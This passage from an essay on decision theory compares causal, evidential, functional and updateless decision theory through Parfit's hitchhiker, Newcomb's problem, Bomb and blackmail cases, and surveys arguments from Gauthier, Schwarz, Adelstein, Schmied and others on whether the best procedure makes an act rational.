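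With the honest driver, she is rescued 99% of the time if her policy is to pay, and only 1% of the time if it is to refuse. With the dishonest driver, paying costs her the fare 99% of the time. Refusing costs her nothing, since in the rare cases when he makes a mistake, he drives her to town and she keeps her money.

| Fare | Gain from paying, honest driver | Cost of paying, dishonest driver | Paying is better if dishonest drivers per honest one are below |
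|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,010 | $990 | about 989 |
| $100,000 | $881,000 | $99,000 | about 8.9 |
| $500,000 | $485,000 | $495,000 | about 0.98 |

The last column compares her chances of meeting each kind of driver. At the original fare of $1,000, paying is the best policy unless nearly every driver she might meet is dishonest. At $500,000, refusing is already slightly better when honest and dishonest drivers are equally common. If she could tell the drivers apart, she would pay only the honest ones, so a dishonest driver benefits from making the breakdown look like an accident.

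A follower of CDT has nothing to fear from the driver as long as he can't make her commit herself in the desert, because he foresees that she would refuse to pay in town. The blackmail victim in one of Schwarz's examples would be safe in the same way if others knew he would refuse to pay. But honest drivers leave the follower of CDT to die. Whether her procedure is better than one that pays depends on the fare and on which drivers are on the road. UDT takes both from the traveller's prior, so two travellers who follow it perfectly may have different policies if they disagree about how many drivers are honest.

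The follower of CDT loses her protection if the dishonest driver brings a binding contract and won't take anyone who doesn't sign. Once she is in the desert, signing would save her life, so she signs. He can foresee this, so he strands her. A follower of UDT who could recognise such a driver would have a policy of refusing to sign. At a fare of $100,000, signing would cost her $99,000 on average. Refusing would cost her the equivalent of $10,000 on average, because he would almost always leave her alone, but if he stranded her by mistake, she would turn down the contract and die.

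## Is an act rational because the best procedure prescribes it?

A follower of UDT who turns down the dishonest driver's contract dies for a policy that was the best one by her prior. Most critics accept this about the policy but deny that it makes her refusal rational. The argument they reject is short:

1. This decision procedure is the best one to have.
2. It prescribes this act.
3. So this act is rational.

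Adelstein grants that something like FDT may describe the dispositions a person would want. But he holds that a theory of rational choice answers a different question, which is what it is wise to do once the situation has arrived. On his view, both premises can be true and the conclusion false. A defender of the argument therefore needs a further principle that an act is rational if a rational procedure prescribes it.

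An act is not always rational just because the best procedure prescribes it, as Parfit's man with the drug shows. Burning his manuscripts is irrational even though it comes from the best disposition available to him. A defender of UDT can answer that the burning did nothing to drive the robber away, whereas the driver in the hitchhiker problem was predicting the payment itself. UDT requires only a principle that covers the acts on which the policy's benefits depend.

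### Gauthier's two answers

Gauthier gave the classic defence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Schwarz names it as a forerunner of FDT, along with Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". Gauthier compares people who always do what is best for themselves at the time with people who keep mutually beneficial agreements as long as they expect others to keep them too. If people can tell the two kinds apart well enough, the second kind get more offers of cooperation and end up better off. Gauthier concludes that the second kind have the rational disposition, and that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. He reasons that rationality is supposed to serve the agent's interests, so if people do worse by judging each act separately, they should judge dispositions instead.

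Parfit thought this gave people a reason only to acquire the disposition. The first premise also depends on when we judge the disposition. Once the traveller has reached town, if she will never need another lift, her disposition to pay can do her no more good and is about to cost her $1,000. From then on, the best disposition to have is one that keeps the money. So the premise is true only if "best to have" means best to have had while the driver was deciding. UDT does judge dispositions that way, since it ranks policies by the prior. But the critic objects that she no longer occupies that standpoint, so the argument can't persuade him that she should still be guided by it.

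Gauthier later retreated to a weaker principle. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent can expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. Some of the cases discussed so far pass this test and others fail it.

| Case | If she follows through | If she had never been so disposed | Follow through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | alive and $1,000 poorer | almost certainly dead in the desert | yes |
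| Adelstein's sleeper, thirty years on | decades of life, one leg | almost certainly never woken | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | $100 poorer | no loss | no |
| Blackmail, after the blackmailer's mistake | ruined | the price of the ransom | no |
| Bomb, with the bomb in view | burned to death | $100 poorer | no |

UDT recommends following through in all five cases. Someone who would pay the driver but can't accept burning to death can therefore take the principled position that a policy binds her only where it has left her better off.

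An agent who takes this position loses some of the benefits of UDT. She still gains from being trustworthy, but no longer from being willing to suffer a pointless loss. A blackmailer who can predict her response will threaten her, because he foresees that she will then drop her policy of refusing. In Bomb, she nearly always has to pay the $100.

### Wanting to be bound

A second argument for the step is that a theory seems better if its followers never want, by its own standard, to be prevented from following it. A follower of CDT who expects to face Newcomb's boxes would pay up to $979,000, before the forecast, for a contract that stops her from doing what CDT will later recommend. A follower of UDT never wants such a contract, because she would act as it requires anyway.

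Someone who wishes to be bound isn't always reasoning badly. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. She enjoys each piece, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking it. She reasons the same way about every piece, takes them all and loses the Garden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that she may be perfectly rational throughout, and that she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself.

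Eve's case has no best policy, since taking a million and one pieces beats taking a million, so UDT's formula has nothing to select. Newcomb's problem has a best policy and only one choice to make, so the example doesn't vindicate CDT there. It does show that the fact that an agent would pay to be bound doesn't by itself imply that her unbound acts are irrational.

UDT also avoids the wish only because it keeps consulting the prior. A friend who cared only about the agent's welfare would advise her beforehand to be someone who takes Left in Bomb. But if he were standing beside her as she reached for the bomb, he would drag her away. A follower of CDT has the same conflict between the earlier and later standpoints, and resolves it in favour of the later one.

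### Thirty years later

In Adelstein's case, a predictor woke a sleeper because he forecast that she would cut off her leg thirty years later. This is a cleaner test than Bomb of whether an act is rational because the best procedure prescribes it. The predictor was right about her and her policy has benefited her, but she owes him nothing, so gratitude and promise-keeping can't explain why the act seems required. Adelstein asks whether it is rational for her to cut when the time comes. He warns the reader not to ask instead whether she is better off for having the disposition, which everyone grants.

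The thirty years make the difficulty about time worse. The disposition stopped being useful to her when she woke and can now only hurt her, and she has decades to get rid of it, but UDT requires her to keep it. Suppose a clinic offers a free treatment that would make her unable to go through with the act. A follower of CDT accepts at once, but a follower of UDT has to refuse, because the predictor was forecasting whether she would really cut off her leg, and someone who would take the treatment wouldn't. If a life with both legs is worth 100 to her and losing a leg lowers that by 20, the policy of refusing treatment and cutting averages 0.999 × 80 = 79.9, while accepting treatment averages 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

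One of Adelstein's readers accepts all this. He thinks cutting is correct, though he isn't sure he would have the courage, and he objects to the phrase "for no benefit", since waking up was the benefit. Adelstein answers, as he does about Bomb, that she knows the act itself will bring her nothing. They agree on every fact about the case but disagree about whether a benefit she already has, and can't now lose, can be a reason to act.

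Schwarz gives a smaller example of the same deadlock. A man will be ruined if his indiscretion becomes public, unless he makes a single payment of $1 to a very reliable blackmailer. He will never be in such a position again, so refusing would deter nobody. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz objects that avoiding blackmail is no longer "something you can choose".

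An engineer designing this man, however, might well build him to refuse, because her choice of rule would affect whether anyone ever blackmailed him. Committing him to a rule in advance and choosing for him once he is blackmailed are different decisions with different options, and Schwarz sees no reason why the answer to the first should settle the second. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees, since neither side has neutral premises to argue from.

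### Who ends up richer?

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to break the deadlock by judging theories of rational choice on how well their followers do, and they say their own agents "win". Everyone agrees on how much money each person in Newcomb's problem takes home, but there are several ways to compare those amounts, and each favours a different theory.

| What one compares | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Theory it favours |
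|---|---|---|---|
| people who in fact chose each option | one-boxers are $979,000 ahead | abstainers are $979,000 ahead | EDT |
| one agent's possible acts, with all else unchanged | two-boxing is $1,000 ahead | smoking is $1,000 ahead | CDT |
| possible procedures, installed before any forecast | one-boxing is $979,000 ahead | smoking is $1,000 ahead | FDT and UDT |

The $979,000 in the lesion column again assumes that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, and that 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, against 1% of everyone else. Adelstein uses the first row to argue against FDT, saying that followers of EDT tend to end up better off than other people in the lesion case because they smoke less and smokers have worse health. That holds only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT. If an experimenter assigned theories at random, followers of EDT would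 have the lesion as often as everyone else and would only miss the pleasure of smoking. A defender of FDT can fairly call this the better comparison, but she is then judging theories by what they cause, and the causal theorist will ask why she doesn't judge acts the same way.

The claim that FDT "gets more utility" begs the question if it is meant to decide between the theories. Adelstein notes that a follower of CDT can equally claim to get the most utility causally, and a follower of EDT can claim to get the most evidentially.

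Yudkowsky and Soares try to keep the comparison neutral by limiting it to "fair" dilemmas, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz doubts that this helps. If "depends" means that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT often does best. If it means something closer to control, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's payoff also depends on the opaque box's contents, which she can't control.

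Adelstein adds a predictor who gives a million dollars to people he expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is less of a problem for UDT than it looks. Suppose he is also right 99% of the time, and the agent knows she will meet him and Newcomb's predictor once each. A policy of taking one box from Newcomb's predictor earns her an average of $990,000 there and $10,000 from the new predictor, for a total of $1,000,000. A policy of taking both boxes earns her an average of $11,000 and $990,000, for a total of $1,001,000, so a follower of UDT would take both. The new predictor leaves her poorer only if she gave him too little weight in her prior.

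Schwarz's Procreation case is harder to accommodate. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is certain that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose his life is worth 100 without a child and 20 with one, never existing is worth 0, and there is a 90% chance that he wouldn't exist if FDT advised against having children. Then FDT values not having a child at 0.1 × 100 = 10 and having one at 20, so if he follows FDT, he has the child and is miserable. If he follows CDT, he takes his own existence as settled, has no child and gets the life worth 100.

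A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the story can't go back forever. If every ancestor had reasoned this way with certainty, the first would have had no reason to have a child and the line would never have begun. Schwarz replied that he meant his cases to involve probabilities, so nothing in them is impossible.

Procreation challenges the first premise. An engineer building only the son would give him a rule against having children, since the father has already made his choice. FDT recommends a different rule because it evaluates what would happen if the procedure gave a different output for everyone who runs it. The best procedure for all its users to share may not be the best one for this man to have, and the argument for the step usually relies on the procedure being best for the individual who has it.

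Schwarz offers another explanation of why agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins seem so sensible, which is that they may have different preferences. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a prisoner minds her twin's years as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, her silence means two years in total and her confession means ten. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes much better, so even a follower of CDT will do it. Likewise, a follower of CDT who is so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit will refuse a blackmailer. Evolution could have given people such preferences without giving them a new theory of rational choice.

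Standard decision theories are supported by "representation theorems", which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preference, without comparing agents' results. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one such theorem, due to the philosopher James Joyce, adapts easily to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because Joyce's theorem requires an agent who supposes that she does something to be certain, under that supposition, that she does it. But if the blackmail victim supposes that FDT recommends refusing, then under that supposition probably nobody blackmails him, so he never refuses anything. A theorem that did fit FDT would help its defenders more than another example in which agents who follow FDT end up richer.

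### Resolute choice

Philosophers who study planning have a middle position, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Schmied summarises it as the view that following through on a plan can be rational even after the plan has become locally harmful. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a resolute agent as one willing to stick to a plan even if she believes it conflicts with what she prefers from her current perspective.

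She begins by asking why anyone would commit to anything. If the agent prefers the option she committed to, the commitment looks redundant, and if she doesn't, keeping it looks irrational. She answers that some benefits are available only to people who can act against their preferences at the time. Someone who wants to save for retirement may prefer every payday to spend that month's money and leave the saving to her later selves, since no single contribution matters much. She then never saves, although at every point in her life she would have preferred a plan in which she always saved a little.

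She could solve this with a precommitment, such as a pension scheme that penalises withdrawals. Andreou suggests that this may be needlessly roundabout. If a rational person can resolve to save and then do it, she needs the penalty only to make up for a failure of rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about contracts in Newcomb's problem.

Some of the arguments for resoluteness that Andreou examines concern whether it is rational to reconsider a decision at all. A saver with a sensible plan may have good reason not to reconsider it every payday. This reasoning helps with temptation but does little for the agent in Bomb, who can hardly avoid reconsidering. The saver who gives in will also regret it at seventy, whereas an agent who pays $100 to avoid the bomb will always be glad she did.

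Other arguments, like the one at the start of this section, first assess the agent's way of deliberating and then approve the acts it leads to. Andreou thinks the contrast between assessing acts and assessing procedures may be too simple. She proposes distinguishing instead between judging something as a whole and judging it as it unfolds through time. She argues that if we judge acts and procedures in the same way, our verdicts on them won't conflict.

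The hitchhiker case fits this well. A life that includes the rescue and the payment is better as a whole than one that ends in the desert, and the procedure that leads to it is better too. Judged from the moment of arrival, both paying and being disposed to pay are losses. The verdicts on the procedure and the act conflict only if one judges the procedure by the whole life and the act from the moment of arrival. This counts against critics who treat "good disposition, irrational act" as a stable result, but it doesn't settle which way of judging is right, which is the whole dispute in Bomb.

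Unlike UDT, resoluteness also requires the agent to have adopted a plan. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when she is in front of the boxes has no earlier plan to stick to.

### Keeping faith with a past self

Schmied proposes to keep UDT's practical advice but give up the claim that following it is rational. Everyone agrees that it would be good to be bound to refuse a blackmailer who predicts well, so he suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this "the great commitment" and thinks it is good by definition. Decision theory can go on studying which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" studies how people should make their future selves act irrationally. The agent who takes the box with the bomb acts out of loyalty to her past self, and she can admit that her choice makes no sense by the ordinary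 standard.

The commitment isn't quite good by definition, because a follower of CDT has reason to make it only for forecasts not yet made. That is also why the code she adopted on Wednesday takes both boxes from Monday's predictor. Yudkowsky raised this in a comment, saying that CDT's grand commitment turns into Son-of-CDT and loses every commitment race. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to distinguish someone who will make the commitment from someone who already follows FDT. Another commenter pointed out that, similarly, someone who commits today based on her current beliefs has reason to ignore only what she learns afterwards.

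Loyalty then has to motivate her when the time comes, which raises Andreou's puzzle again. Schmied's agent feels that she would hate herself if she took the safe box. If that feeling outweighs her fear of burning, she prefers Left, and CDT recommends it too, just as it recommends that the proud blackmail victim defy the blackmailer. She then needs no new kind of norm. If the feeling doesn't outweigh her fear, she takes Left against her overall preference, and Schmied has to explain why she should obey the new norm.

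One reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour what his past self would have wanted, but would not burn to death for it. Another wrote a different ending to Schmied's story, in which the agent sees the bomb and concludes that she was never as committed as she thought. Her reasoning is sound unless she started with almost no doubt that she would take Left. Suppose she was 99% sure beforehand. The bomb is nearly certain to be there if she would take Right, and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of being there if she would take Left. Once she has seen it, she should put the chance that she will take Left at about one in ten billion trillion.

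Dai objects to the proposal because he thinks settling what "rational" means is more important than making UDT's advice palatable, since the word is tied to what people ought to do. Until someone rules out a more elegant account, on which people should always do what is rational, he doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replies that one could describe decision and commitment as two sides of rationality. Dai worries that a compromise made to win people over might be hard to take back, and would leave everyone with a more confused concept.

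Schmied partly agrees. He says in a footnote that his framing ultimately fails, because nobody can really avoid the metaphysical questions, and that UDT's defenders are closer to the truth. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to the series of essays, he presents commitment theory as the place to start the discussion. He says the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend.

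### What professional philosophers think

Few academic decision theorists accept FDT, and perhaps none do. Adelstein first counted one, Ben Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares. Levinstein then commented that he had never believed in FDT, though he thought it was a fun view. He gave most of his credence to CDT when he wrote the paper, and has since moved most of it to EDT because he finds the philosopher Arif Ahmed persuasive. Adelstein changed his count to zero. Another commenter suggested that Nevin Climenhaga is very sympathetic to FDT, though perhaps not a full adherent. Adelstein opposes FDT and his count was not a survey, but nobody in the discussion named a clear adherent.

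Adelstein says that newcomers to philosophy often find something like FDT attractive, while specialists who have considered it at length nearly all reject it and have published their reasons. He thinks this is strong evidence against the theory. One of his readers asked who the relevant experts are in a field where no experiment ever shows that they were wrong. That seems a fair reason to doubt how much expert agreement can settle, particularly on the step from procedures to acts, where Schwarz himself says he has no proof.

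Schwarz's experience as a referee also shows that rejection can mean several things. He reviewed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and recommended that they resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round. Schwarz thought it made a significant point, and says that disagreeing with its conclusion was no reason to turn it down. He complained that it was unclear, neglected earlier work such as Gauthier's and supported its main claims badly.

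Some of those involved suspect that the two sides aren't answering the same question. Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the disagreement to semantics, including what people mean by "right", and MacAskill, who says that FDT isn't playing the same game as CDT and EDT. In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who has written on FDT with Levinstein, says he believes that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision algorithm, and that Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. He compares this to the old conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT and UDT are making the much stranger claim that the act that looks irrational from where the agent stands is the correct one.
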